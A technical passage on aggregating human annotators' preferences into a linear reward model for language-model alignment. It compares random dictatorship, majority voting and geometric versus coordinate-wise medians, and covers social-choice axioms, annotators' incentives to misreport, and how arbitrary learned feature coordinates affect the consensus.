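The loss rises as people disagree more. On the Community Alignment dataset, random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than coin flips would have, but so did pooled training and the mean vector. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other two methods.

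The last column matters because the votes in these experiments are predictions from fitted vectors. On Moral Machine, the vectors predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices, so many of the simulated votes are probably not the ones those people would have cast. The experiments also didn't include majority voting or either median, so they show how much worse random dictatorship does than the mean, but not whether voting is better than taking a median.

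Random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of welfare. Suppose ten annotators vote on one kind of query, and the verdict is +100 for one of them and −1 for each of the other nine. Random dictatorship gives the first answer 10% of the time, for an average welfare of −3.64. Always giving the first answer would achieve +4.55. Majority rule would always give the other answer and do worse still, at −4.55. Any procedure that counts only the signs of verdicts ignores how strongly people feel, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that none of their four datasets showed this pattern of a small group caring intensely and a large majority mildly opposed.

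They state several other limits. The theorems assume that each person's reward is linear in a fixed feature map, so they hold only approximately if training changes the features or the features omit something people care about. The developer must know, at least roughly, which queries the model will receive. The authors don't claim that 15 dimensions are enough to describe preferences over language-model answers.

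### Majorities that no weight vector can satisfy

The annotator vectors in the three-annotator example are (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). When x = (1, 0), the verdicts are −1, 3 and −1, so the majority rejects the first answer. When x = (0, 1), the verdicts are −1, −1 and 3, so the majority again rejects the first answer. When x = (1, 1), the verdicts are −2, 2 and 2, so the majority favours the first answer. No weight vector can agree with all three majorities, because both weights would have to be negative and their sum positive.

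Every rule that returns a weight vector therefore has to go against at least one majority, and the choice of axes can decide which.

| Rule | Consensus vector | Agrees with the majority on |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, axes as given | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Coordinate-wise median, axes turned by 45° | (1, 1) | (1, 1) only |
| Coordinate-wise median, φ₂ replaced with φ₂ − φ₁ | (3, −1) | (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
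| Geometric median, axes as given | (−0.155, −0.155) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333) | (1, 1) only |

The coordinate-wise median always agrees with the majority on queries that point along its axes, so a developer who chooses the axes also chooses the queries on which that agreement is guaranteed.

Now suppose that the three queries are equally likely and that the model follows the majority on each. Its impact is

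½ · ⅓ · [−(1, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 1)] = (0, 0).

The only weight vector with zero impact is the zero vector, so three clear majority decisions compile into a model that answers every query by flipping a coin. Random dictatorship gives the same result, because the average votes on the three queries are −⅓, −⅓ and +⅓.

The geometry of the feasible set shows why. There are eight ways to answer three queries with certainty. Six of them map to the corners of a hexagon, and a model can approach any of these by scaling up a suitable weight vector. The other two, the pattern of the majorities and its exact opposite, both map to the centre, where the zero vector is.

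Compiling doesn't make anybody worse off in this example, because following the three majorities was already no better than flipping coins. Compared with a coin flip, the second annotator loses 1.5 on the first query, gains 0.5 on the second and gains 1 on the third, for a total of zero. The totals for the other two annotators are also zero. Average welfare is +0.22 for a model that always follows the sign of the mean vector's verdict and −0.22 for one that follows the coordinate-wise median in the given axes.

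The outcome changes if some queries are more common than others. If half the queries are (1, 1), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (0, 1), majority voting compiles into about (0.42, 0.42). This model gives the first answer 60% of the time on (1, 0) and (0, 1), against the majority, and 70% of the time on (1, 1). If only a fifth of the queries are (1, 1) and the rest are split equally between the other two, the compiled vector is about (−0.53, −0.53), which reverses all three of the model's preferences. The mix of queries therefore decides which majorities prevail, as the axes did for the coordinate-wise median. The mix seems a better basis, because a developer can measure what people ask a model, whereas the axes of a network's features may be an accident of training. But a developer who selects the queries can still influence the result.

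If the three queries belong to different prompts, a reward that isn't linear in the features could agree with all three majorities. But the queries could also compare three answers to the same prompt, with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The majority then prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No reward function, linear or not, can agree with this Condorcet cycle, because the first answer would need a higher reward than itself.

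### Unanimity and majority axioms for linear rewards

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, introduced the name "linear social choice" for problems of this kind. Each annotator ranks a list of answers according to a linear reward, and the developer must also return a ranking that some linear reward produces. They ask whether a rule satisfies two conditions:

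- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, so does the final ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the rule returns that ranking.

The second condition makes no demands in the three-annotator example, because no linear reward agrees with all the majorities.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to pooled comparisons can violate both conditions under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. In a version of their example, two annotators have the vector (1, 1) and a third has (−1, 0). They compare answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each answer has a near-copy. The first two annotators disagree with the third about every pair of clearly different answers, and the fitted weight vector is about (0.47, 0). The near-copy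 of the last answer has features (−0.01, 0.02). All three annotators prefer it to the original, each by 0.01, but the fitted vector gives it a slightly lower reward.

Halpern and colleagues explain that one set of weights is fitted to all comparisons, so comparisons that are numerous or have large feature differences have the most influence on it. Here the annotators' disagreements determine the weights, and the tiny difference on which they all agree has almost no effect. The mean of the three vectors, (0.33, 0.67), ranks the pair correctly, as does any point in their convex hull. Fitting each annotator separately and taking the geometric median, which lies in that hull, therefore avoids this failure, provided that each fitted vector ranks the pair as its annotator does.

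The theorem also limits what compiled votes can achieve. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, compiled random dictatorship is the same as a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, so it too can reverse a unanimous preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues call their voting procedures unanimous in the sense that the model follows the annotators when all of them have identical vectors, which is a weaker condition than respecting unanimity on every pair.

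Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the winner of each vote must sometimes violate Pareto optimality if its output has to be linear. When no linear reward agrees with all the majorities, the rule has to overrule at least one of them, and it may overrule a unanimous one because the winners alone don't show how close each vote was. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects replace the individual labels on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward.

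Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both conditions, called leximax Copeland subject to PO. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers that it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining answers that some linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Invertible linear changes to the features don't affect the result, since they alter neither the annotators' rankings nor the set of rankings that linear rewards can produce. The guarantee covers only the answers on the list, so a new answer could still get a lower reward than one that every annotator likes less.

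Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons can violate Pareto optimality even when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They show that choosing the comparisons differently can help. If all feature differences have the same length and their directions are spread uniformly over a sphere, then under suitable assumptions a linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible pair of answers, though it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. This condition also depends on the features' units and the angles between their axes, because stretching some features more than others, or shearing them, makes the directions uneven. Only rotating the features or scaling them all by the same factor preserves it.

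*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how far a linear reward is from meeting the axioms. Its method adds a separate correction to each answer's reward and makes the total correction as small as possible while satisfying both axioms. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority requirements to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. The corrections are useless for answers outside the list, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, the resulting linear reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. But the method limits each weight to between −1 and 1, so rotating or rescaling the features can change the reward it returns.

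## How much an annotator gains by misreporting to a geometric median

An annotator can sometimes bring the geometric median closer to their true vector by misreporting it. They can't do this under the coordinate-wise median, so the case for the geometric median is stronger if the gain from lying is small. The gain is the distance between their true vector and the geometric median after an honest report, divided by that distance after the best lie, so a gain of 1 means lying doesn't help. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain has no constant upper bound in the worst case. With many annotators, however, the bound depends on how unevenly the vectors are spread around the geometric median.

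### Three annotators

Suppose one annotator has the vector (0, 0), another is so far to the right that their unit pull always points right, and a third has the vector (0, 2). The three pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart, so the median lies on the line rising from (0, 0) at 60°. The third annotator's report determines how far up that line the median is.

An honest report puts the median at (0.577, 1), which is 1.155 from (0, 2). The nearest point on the line is (0.866, 1.5), at a distance of 1, and the annotator can move the median there by reporting (0, 3). The gain is the ratio of these distances, 2/√3, or about 1.155. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as nearly 1.15, because the full gain requires the second annotator to be infinitely far away.

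In the running three-annotator example, the gain is much smaller. With honest reports, the median is (−0.155, −0.155), which is 3.27 away from the second annotator's vector, (3, −1). Their best lie is to report about (3, −0.4), which moves the median to (0.00, 0.16) and reduces the distance to 3.22, a gain of a factor of 1.014. Exaggerating their vector to (300, −100) would move the median farther away, to (−0.30, −0.38), at a distance of 3.36. An annotator has to know roughly what the others will report to find a lie that helps.

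### The flat ellipse of reachable outcomes

The worst case has four equally large camps of annotators, whose preference vectors are (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1). If X is large, the camps disagree strongly about the first feature and mildly about the second. By symmetry, their geometric median is (0, 0).

An annotator who joins the V annotators in the camps can move the median only to points where the camps' combined pull has length at most 1, because the newcomer's single unit pull has to balance it. At a point z near zero, the combined pull has length V‖Hz‖, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average distance to the camps. Its diagonal entries are 1/(1 + X²)^(3/2) and X²/(1 + X²)^(3/2), and its other entries are zero.

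The reachable points therefore form an ellipse that is X² times as long as it is wide. With X = 10 and V = 4,000, the newcomer can move the median by up to 0.25 on the first feature but only 0.0025 on the second. The camps are far away along the first axis, so moving the median along it hardly changes the direction of their pulls. Moving the median across that axis changes the directions much faster, so the camps' combined pull against the move also grows faster.

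If the newcomer's vector lies outside the ellipse, an honest report puts the median at a point g on the edge. The newcomer's pull there balances the camps' pull, so it has the direction of Hg. For g to be the nearest point on the ellipse, this pull would have to be perpendicular to the edge, in the direction of H²g. The gain depends on the angle between the two directions. For the least favourable vector just outside the ellipse, it approaches

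(1 + X²) / (2X),

which is 5.05 for X = 10 and has no upper limit as X grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain is at least a quarter of this, which is enough to rule out any constant.

The fivefold gain involves tiny distances. In the case with 4,000 annotators, a newcomer with the vector (0.2535, 0.0004) would be about 0.001 from the honest median and could reduce this to about 0.0002. Someone 10 units from the consensus could gain at most about 5%, because the ellipse is only 0.5 long. The ellipse shrinks in proportion to 1/V, so in a large group only people who already have almost exactly what they want can gain by a large factor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also note that the newcomer's vector must be in a very precise place for such a gain, and they think strong incentives to misreport are unlikely in practice.

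They do see a risk of escalation. An annotator's best lie is to report a vector closer than their true one to the line along which the others disagree most. If everyone lied in this way, the reported vectors would be flatter than the true ones, which would increase the gain from lying. The outcome might then depend only on the most polarised feature. The worst-case proof suggests this cycle but doesn't show that it would happen.

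### The skewness bound for many annotators

The general result uses a measure of how much a matrix can turn a vector. For a symmetric matrix S with positive eigenvalues, skewness is

skew(S) = max ‖x‖‖Sx‖ / (x·Sx) − 1, over all nonzero x.

The fraction is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Sx, so skewness is zero when S stretches all directions equally.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the annotators' vectors are independent draws from one distribution. Let r be the distance from the distribution's geometric median to a random annotator's vector, and u the unit vector in that direction. The Hessian of the average distance is then

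H = E[(I − uuᵀ) / r],

where I is the identity matrix. They prove that, with enough annotators, it is very likely that nobody can gain more than 1 + skew(H), plus an arbitrarily small margin.

If Λ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, their bounds on skewness are

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ skew(H) ≤ Λ − 1.

For Λ = 4, this puts skewness between 0.25 and 3. They show that the lower bound is exact in two dimensions, but it is exact in any number of dimensions. If all the eigenvalues lie between m and M, each eigenvalue s satisfies (s − m)(M − s) ≥ 0, and therefore

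‖Hx‖² + mM‖x‖² ≤ (m + M)(x·Hx).

The left side is at least 2√(mM)‖x‖‖Hx‖, so the fraction in the definition is at most (m + M)/(2√(mM)), which equals (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ).

The limit on the gain is close to 1 unless one direction dominates. Suppose there are thousands of features, all annotators are about equally far from the consensus, and one direction accounts for an average share p of the squared distance, with the rest spread evenly over the other directions. Then Λ is about 1/(1 − p).

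| Share along one direction | Λ | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 100 | 5.05 |

The theorem also assumes that the distribution has a smooth density, that the average vector length is finite and that there are at least five features. An annotator's pull changes abruptly when the median passes through their vector, so the proof needs a region around the median that contains no vectors. Random vectors seldom fall close to a given point when there are many features. The proof also has to control how quickly the Hessian changes, using the average of 1/r⁴, where r is the distance from a vector to the median. That average is guaranteed to be finite only when there are five or more features.

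A reward model with 4,096 features easily has enough dimensions, but it may have too few annotators. The theorem gives no threshold, but one condition in the proof requires a number proportional to d², which here is about 17 million times a constant that depends on the distribution. Vectors fitted with an L1 penalty also violate the assumption of a smooth density, because many of their entries are exactly zero.

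### The simulation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect of flatness by drawing 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances c and 1/c. They added 5,000 strategic annotators, about 1% of the voting weight, who all had the same true vector. To choose a true vector that would give this group a strong incentive to lie, they worked out how far the group could move the median along each axis and combined the two extremes. They then searched a grid of nearby vectors for the best report. The gain increased as c grew and the distribution became flatter.

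Two features are fewer than the theorem requires, but the skewness formula still indicates roughly how large the effect is. At c = 10, where the vectors spread ten times as widely along the first axis as along the second, the formula gives a gain of 1.13. At c = 100 it gives 1.34. The four camps with X = 10 are just as flat, but they allow a gain of 5.05. Many normally distributed vectors lie close to the median and limit its movement in both directions, while the camps leave the middle empty. Large gains therefore require polarised annotators as well as a flat distribution.

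### Skewed preferences and skewed medians

Some annotators care more about one feature than another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues model this with a matrix S. The annotator wants ‖S(z − θ)‖ to be small, where z is the consensus vector and θ is their own. The limit on the gain then becomes 1 + skew(S⁻¹HS⁻¹).

Suppose H has diagonal entries 1 and 9, so the first feature is the polarised one. Someone who cares equally about both features can gain at most 1.67. The limit rises to 4.56 if they care three times as much about the first feature, and falls to 1 if they care three times as much about the second. Caring more about the polarised feature is probably more common, since people tend to argue about what matters to them.

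One remedy is the skewed geometric median. The developer multiplies every annotator vector by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹. If Σ is a stretch, this amounts to changing the features' units, so the remedy exploits the geometric median's dependence on units. Lying becomes useless if the Hessian of the skewed distance is a multiple of S². (The paper's theorem has S^(1/2) here, but its own formula requires S².)

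For example, suppose four equal groups have the vectors (8, 0), (−8, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and everyone cares equally about both features. The eigenvalues of H are 1/2 and 1/16, which gives a gain of up to 1.59. If the developer halves the first weight before taking the median and doubles it afterwards, the eigenvalues become equal and the gain falls to 1.

The right Σ is generally hard to find because it depends on the Hessian at the skewed median, which depends on Σ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix exists, whether it is unique up to scale and how to compute it. They suggest H^(−1/2) when each annotator's disagreement lies along one axis of the skew. In the example with four groups, H^(−1/2) shrinks the first weight too much and leaves a gain of 1.14.

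For the four camps, no skew removes the incentive to misreport. Changing the units of the first weight multiplies both eigenvalues by the same factor, so their ratio remains X², and tilting the axes can't make them equal either. A developer therefore can't always remove the incentive by choosing better units, though this example doesn't settle whether a skew could do so for the smooth distributions in the theorem. A skew also suits only annotators who share the same S.

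### Annotators who care about the policy

All these results measure how close the consensus vector is to the annotator's own. Annotators may care more about the trained model's answers, and a small change in distance can have a large effect on those. When the second annotator in the running example reports (3, −0.4), the distance falls by only 1.4%, but the verdict on (1, 1) changes from −0.31 to +0.16, and this annotator wants it to be positive.

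An annotator can gain utility even from a lie that moves the consensus further from their true preferences. Suppose each of the policy's average features can take any value between −1 and 1. After honest reports, both consensus weights are negative, so the policy goes to (−1, −1) and gives the second annotator a utility of −2. If they report (3, 1) instead, the geometric median becomes (0.155, 1), the policy goes to (1, 1) and their utility rises to +2. Their distance from the consensus increases from 3.27 to 3.48, so a limit on the gain in distance does not limit the utility they gain from this lie. Under the coordinate-wise median on the same axes, no lie would raise their utility.

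With thousands of annotators, one person can rarely move the median far enough to reverse the sign of a weight. A coordinated group has more influence and can also manipulate the coordinate-wise median, which, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. In the earlier example with the vectors (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1), each annotator's true vector is 1.1 from the coordinate-wise median. If all three report (0.267, 0.267, 0.267), that distance falls to 0.90 for each of them.

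### Evidence on strategic behaviour

The closest experiment to this problem is in Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, where groups of five people divided money among three projects. Some groups used the mean, and others used the coordinate-wise median, scaled so that the amounts added up to the budget. The scaling lets a voter gain by lying. In one of the paper's examples, a voter who wants the split (20, 20, 60) gets (12.5, 12.5, 75) by voting honestly, but can get exactly the split they want by voting for (35, 35, 30).

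Two of the four sets of preferences in the experiment gave one voter an opportunity like this, and no participant managed to exploit it. Under the mean, where the best lie was often easy to see, participants voted for extremes. They were honest more often under the median, though less often than theory suggests. A lone annotator who can't see the features or the other vectors would probably find it at least as hard to manipulate a geometric median, but a company or campaign with its own analysts might manage it.

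People change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of small sums of money, in five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each (WashU, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*). Those who knew their choices would train an AI adjusted them to teach it to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit. In three later experiments, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) found that participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more. The researchers concluded that people were relying more on intuition than on calculation. An annotator who behaves like this may not report their usual preferences, but isn't trying to find the misreport that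 would benefit them most.

People seem to behave more strategically when they train a system for their own use. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half the participants said they tried to steer recommendations on real platforms. An annotator for a shared model has less influence and less to gain personally.

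Paid workers may also lie for money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite research on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. Neither median would remove that incentive, because it doesn't depend on the consensus vector.

For ordinary paid annotators, honest but unreliable answers may be a more urgent problem than the geometric median's incentive to lie. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The incentive to lie matters more if interest groups can supply many of the annotators.

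## Which coordinates are arbitrary when the features are learned

A reward model that learns its features from comparisons can apply any invertible linear transformation to them, adjust the annotator vectors to match, and fit the data equally well. The features' orientation, their units and the angles between their axes are therefore arbitrary. The geometric median is equivariant under rotations, which protects it only against changes in orientation. That is enough if training also penalises the size of the features and the size of the annotator vectors separately, but several published reward models penalise something else.

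### The reward-feature model

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues learns features and annotator vectors together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, the sum of

−log σ(θᵢ·x)

over all recorded choices, where x is the feature difference between the answer that annotator i chose and the other one. (The paper's formula for this step leaves out σ, but the Bradley-Terry model behind it includes σ.)

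The researchers simulated the annotators in order to know their true preferences. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, the number of adverbs and the number of words that were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each annotator liked or disliked each property. Without access to these properties, the model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 annotators on about 61,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then fitted a preference vector to each of 500 new annotators.

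| Choices from each new annotator | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, which gives everyone the same rewards, predicted 62.6%.

The test with existing reward models as annotators used only pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. Training used the choices of all but one annotator, and the remaining annotator's preferences were predicted from 50 of its choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases.

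These accuracies depend only on the signs of the verdicts, so they can't be used to tell whether the features are in the right coordinates. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use, and each weight as how much an annotator values that criterion. The loss doesn't support this reading, because other features with other weights fit the same choices exactly as well.

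### What the loss leaves free

The loss depends on the features x and the annotator vectors θᵢ only through the verdicts θᵢ·x. Multiplying every feature list by an invertible matrix A and every annotator vector by A⁻ᵀ leaves the verdicts unchanged, and therefore the loss. The network can represent this change exactly because its features come from a linear last layer. If that layer's matrix is M, training could just as well have arrived at AM.

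With 32 features, A has 1,024 entries that can vary freely. Specifying a rotation takes 496 numbers, which leaves 528 for changes of units and of the angles between axes. Equivariance under rotations therefore removes slightly less than half of the freedom in A.

With enough annotators, the data determine the feature differences up to an invertible linear change. Suppose two trained models give every annotator the same score difference on every pair, and let x and x′ be a pair's feature differences in the two models. Choose d annotators whose vectors are linearly independent in both models, and stack their vectors as the rows of a matrix L in one model and L′ in the other. Then Lx = L′x′, so x′ = L′⁻¹Lx, with the same matrix L′⁻¹L for every pair. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the corresponding result for models that choose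 among many options, such as language models predicting the next word. When they trained one such model twice with two features, the features from the two runs lined up after a linear change.

The freedom is even larger when there are fewer annotators than features. In one test, Barreto and colleagues trained 32 features on the choices of four simulated annotators, so at least 28 independent directions in feature space affected nobody's reward. The coordinate-wise median can give weight to directions like these. Suppose three annotators have the vectors (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Each vector's entries sum to zero, so adding 1 to all three features of an answer changes no annotator's reward. But the coordinate-wise median is (−1, −1, −1), which lowers the answer's reward by 3. The consensus reward then depends only on the sum of the features, which no annotator's choices have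 influenced. The geometric median can't do this, because it lies in the convex hull of the annotators' vectors, so its entries also sum to zero.

None of this freedom affects individual annotators' rewards. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose treatments for patients whose relevant traits are hidden. It proves that the proposed method recovers the traits only up to an invertible linear change and a shift, and that this is enough to predict each treatment's effect. An ordinary regression on the changed traits gives different coefficients but the same predictions. The same is true when we fit an annotator's vector by logistic regression without a penalty. With an L2 penalty, the predictions stay the same only if the change is a rotation.

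The choice of coordinates matters once a developer combines the vectors by a rule that is not affine equivariant. In the three-annotator example, replacing φ₂ with φ₂ − φ₁ changes the geometric median's score for (1, 1) from −0.31 to +1.15. Two training runs could produce these two sets of features and the same rewards for every annotator, but different consensus rewards.

### When only rotations remain

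There is a case in which equivariance under rotations is exactly what a developer needs. Suppose that the features are free numbers instead of the outputs of a network. Let Θ be a table with one annotator vector in each row and F a table with one feature difference in each row, so that ΘFᵀ contains every annotator's verdict on every pair. Training adds a penalty proportional to

‖Θ‖² + ‖F‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Among all tables that give the same verdicts, those with the smallest penalty differ only by a rotation. The proof has four steps:

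1. If ΘFᵀ has rank d, all other tables with the same verdicts have the form ΘA⁻¹ and FAᵀ for some invertible A.
2. Write G for AᵀA and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The penalty of the new tables is tr(ΘᵀΘG⁻¹) + tr(FᵀFG), so it depends on A only through G.
3. This expression is strictly convex in G, so exactly one G minimises it.
4. If two matrices A and B have the same G, then (BA⁻¹)ᵀ(BA⁻¹) = A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹ = I, so B is A followed by a rotation.

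At the minimum, ΘᵀΘ = FᵀF, and the penalty is twice the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of ΘFᵀ. With one annotator, one pair and one feature, a weight of 4 and a feature difference of 1 give a verdict of 4 and a penalty of 17. A weight and a difference of 2 give the same verdict with a penalty of 8, and so do −2 and −2, so only the sign remains arbitrary. Penalizing the two tables with different strengths changes the result only by a uniform scaling, and the geometric median is equivariant under that too.

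Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, prove a similar result for networks that compress data with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. With no penalty, or with a penalty on the product of the two matrices, any invertible change of the compressed data can be made without affecting the loss. Separate penalties on the two matrices allow only rotations. They began the work after noticing that a trained network had recovered directions that an unpenalised one cannot learn, and its code turned out to use separate penalties.

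With separate penalties, two training runs that make the same predictions give the same consensus reward under the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median can give different rewards, because the two runs may orient the feature axes differently. This consistency across runs is the strongest argument for using the geometric median with learned features.

However, under the penalties, the units and angles depend on the training data. In the three-annotator example, suppose the penalties are too weak to alter any verdicts noticeably. If the data contain equal numbers of pairs with feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the geometric median's verdict on (1, 1) is +0.63 with the features at the minimum. If pairs with the difference (1, −1) replace those with (1, 1), the verdict on (1, 1) becomes −0.38, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

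The sign changes because the penalties balance the two tables. Where annotators disagree strongly but the pairs in the data differ little, larger features and smaller weights reduce the total penalty. In the first dataset, this shrinks the annotators' disagreement along (1, −1), so the two who favour the answer are closer together and the median moves towards them. A developer can therefore change the consensus by collecting a different mix of comparisons, even if no annotator's fitted reward changes.

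The form of the penalty also matters. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) points out that two penalties can each determine the user and item vectors uniquely but give different distances between users. The geometric median depends on those distances, so although separate penalties make its result reproducible, the result still depends on the developer's choices.

### Other penalties and constraints

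*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares the two kinds of penalty in recommender systems that use the inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector to predict whether the user will like the item. It studies the cosine of the angle between vectors, which, like the geometric median, doesn't depend on how the axes are rotated but does depend on how they are stretched. The cosines are unique when the penalties are separate, but when the penalty is on the product, stretching the coordinates gives equally good models with different cosines, including an extreme case in which each item is similar only to itself.

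They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and three reasonable choices of units gave very different patterns of similarity between items. They cite earlier work in which the penalty on the product predicted held-out data better, so a developer who chooses the penalty by accuracy may choose the one that leaves more freedom in the choice of coordinates.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* uses this kind of penalty in a reward model. It gives each user weights on a few shared directions and penalises the size of the combined direction, so any invertible change of the shared directions leaves the whole objective the same. The paper therefore reports only combined directions, which such a change cannot affect. A median of the users' weights could still depend on which shared directions were used.

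Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that either the features or the user vectors tended to grow large during training. They recognised that any invertible matrix could be applied to the features if the user vectors were adjusted to compensate, and they added an L2 penalty on the user vectors alone. This penalty has no minimum when the features are unconstrained, because doubling every feature and halving every user's weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the predicted choices, and this can be repeated indefinitely. In practice, the starting point and the length of training determine where the features end up. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which probably makes the coordinates more repeatable on the same data.

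Some models restrict the weights instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), like LoRe, requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This still leaves some stretches free. With three base rewards, a model can replace the weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) with

(¾w₁ + ¼w₂, ¼w₁ + ¾w₂, w₃)

and exaggerate the difference between the first two base rewards to compensate. The new weights are also nonnegative and add up to 1. The change halves the difference between each user's first two weights but leaves the third weight alone, so it can move the geometric median.

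Another option is to fix the lengths of the vectors. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. But a reward model's data involve only differences between the features of two answers, and any vector of length up to 2 is the difference of two vectors of length 1. If each prompt has only two answers, a flexible network can therefore produce the changed feature differences, after shrinking them all if necessary, while keeping every feature vector at length 1.

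A developer can also remove the freedom to rotate by penalizing each coordinate with a different strength. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that with such penalties only reflections remain at the minimum. If a reward model's free features and annotator vectors have these penalties, and the singular values of the verdict table ΘFᵀ all differ, the axes line up with the table's principal directions. Only the signs of the coordinates stay free, and flipping a coordinate's sign just flips the sign of its median.

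| Penalty | Changes that remain free | Reproducible median |
|---|---|---|
| None, or on products of features and weights | All invertible linear changes | Neither |
| Separate, equal for all coordinates | Rotations | Geometric |
| Separate, different for each coordinate | Sign changes | Both |

In the three-annotator example, the principal directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for both datasets, so the coordinate-wise median along these axes would give (1, 1) a score of +2 in both. But the axes depend on the annotators' reports, so an annotator could gain by misreporting to rotate them.

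### Weight decay in a neural network

Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and acts much like a squared penalty. In one special case, weight decay provides the separate penalties that leave only rotations free. If the body of the network is frozen, the features are Mh, where h is the body's fixed output and M is the last layer's matrix. With equal decay on M and Θ, the four-step proof works with M in place of the feature table, so different minimisers for the same rewards differ only by a rotation.

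When the body also learns, the penalty applies to the weights, not to the features they produce. One training run may produce large values of h in some direction, so that small entries in M are enough there, while another run does the reverse. Balancing Θ against M then gives the annotator vectors different shapes in the two runs, even if every annotator's rewards are the same. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep models as in linear ones, because developers often combine several kinds of regularisation and may apply different ones to different layers.

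Training may also stop long before weight decay has much effect. Under gradient descent with small steps and no decay, the imbalance ΘᵀΘ − MMᵀ stays constant. With decay of strength λ and learning rate η, each update multiplies it by about 1 − 2λη. Barreto and colleagues made 6,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.00001, so a decay strength of 0.1 would have removed only 1.2% of the initial imbalance. The units and angles of the learned features would then depend mainly on the initial values. If Θ and M both start much smaller than they finish, they end up nearly balanced anyway, but this doesn't balance Θ against the features.

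### Frozen encoders and special axes

Many developers avoid joint training by fitting each annotator's vector to the outputs of a frozen network. The coordinates then stay the same each time the fit is repeated, so both medians are reproducible. But the coordinates are still arbitrary, because they were set when the network was trained. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers the final features of language models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Two such models can predict text identically and have features that differ by any invertible linear transformation. A developer who switches to an equally good network could therefore get a different consensus from the same annotators.

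The axes of a trained network may not be completely arbitrary, though. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so rotating the features can change how training proceeds. If this led every run to the same axes, apart from their order, signs and units, the coordinate-wise median would be reproducible and the geometric median would not. Adam doesn't guarantee this, because the starting values can still determine which quantity ends up along which axis.

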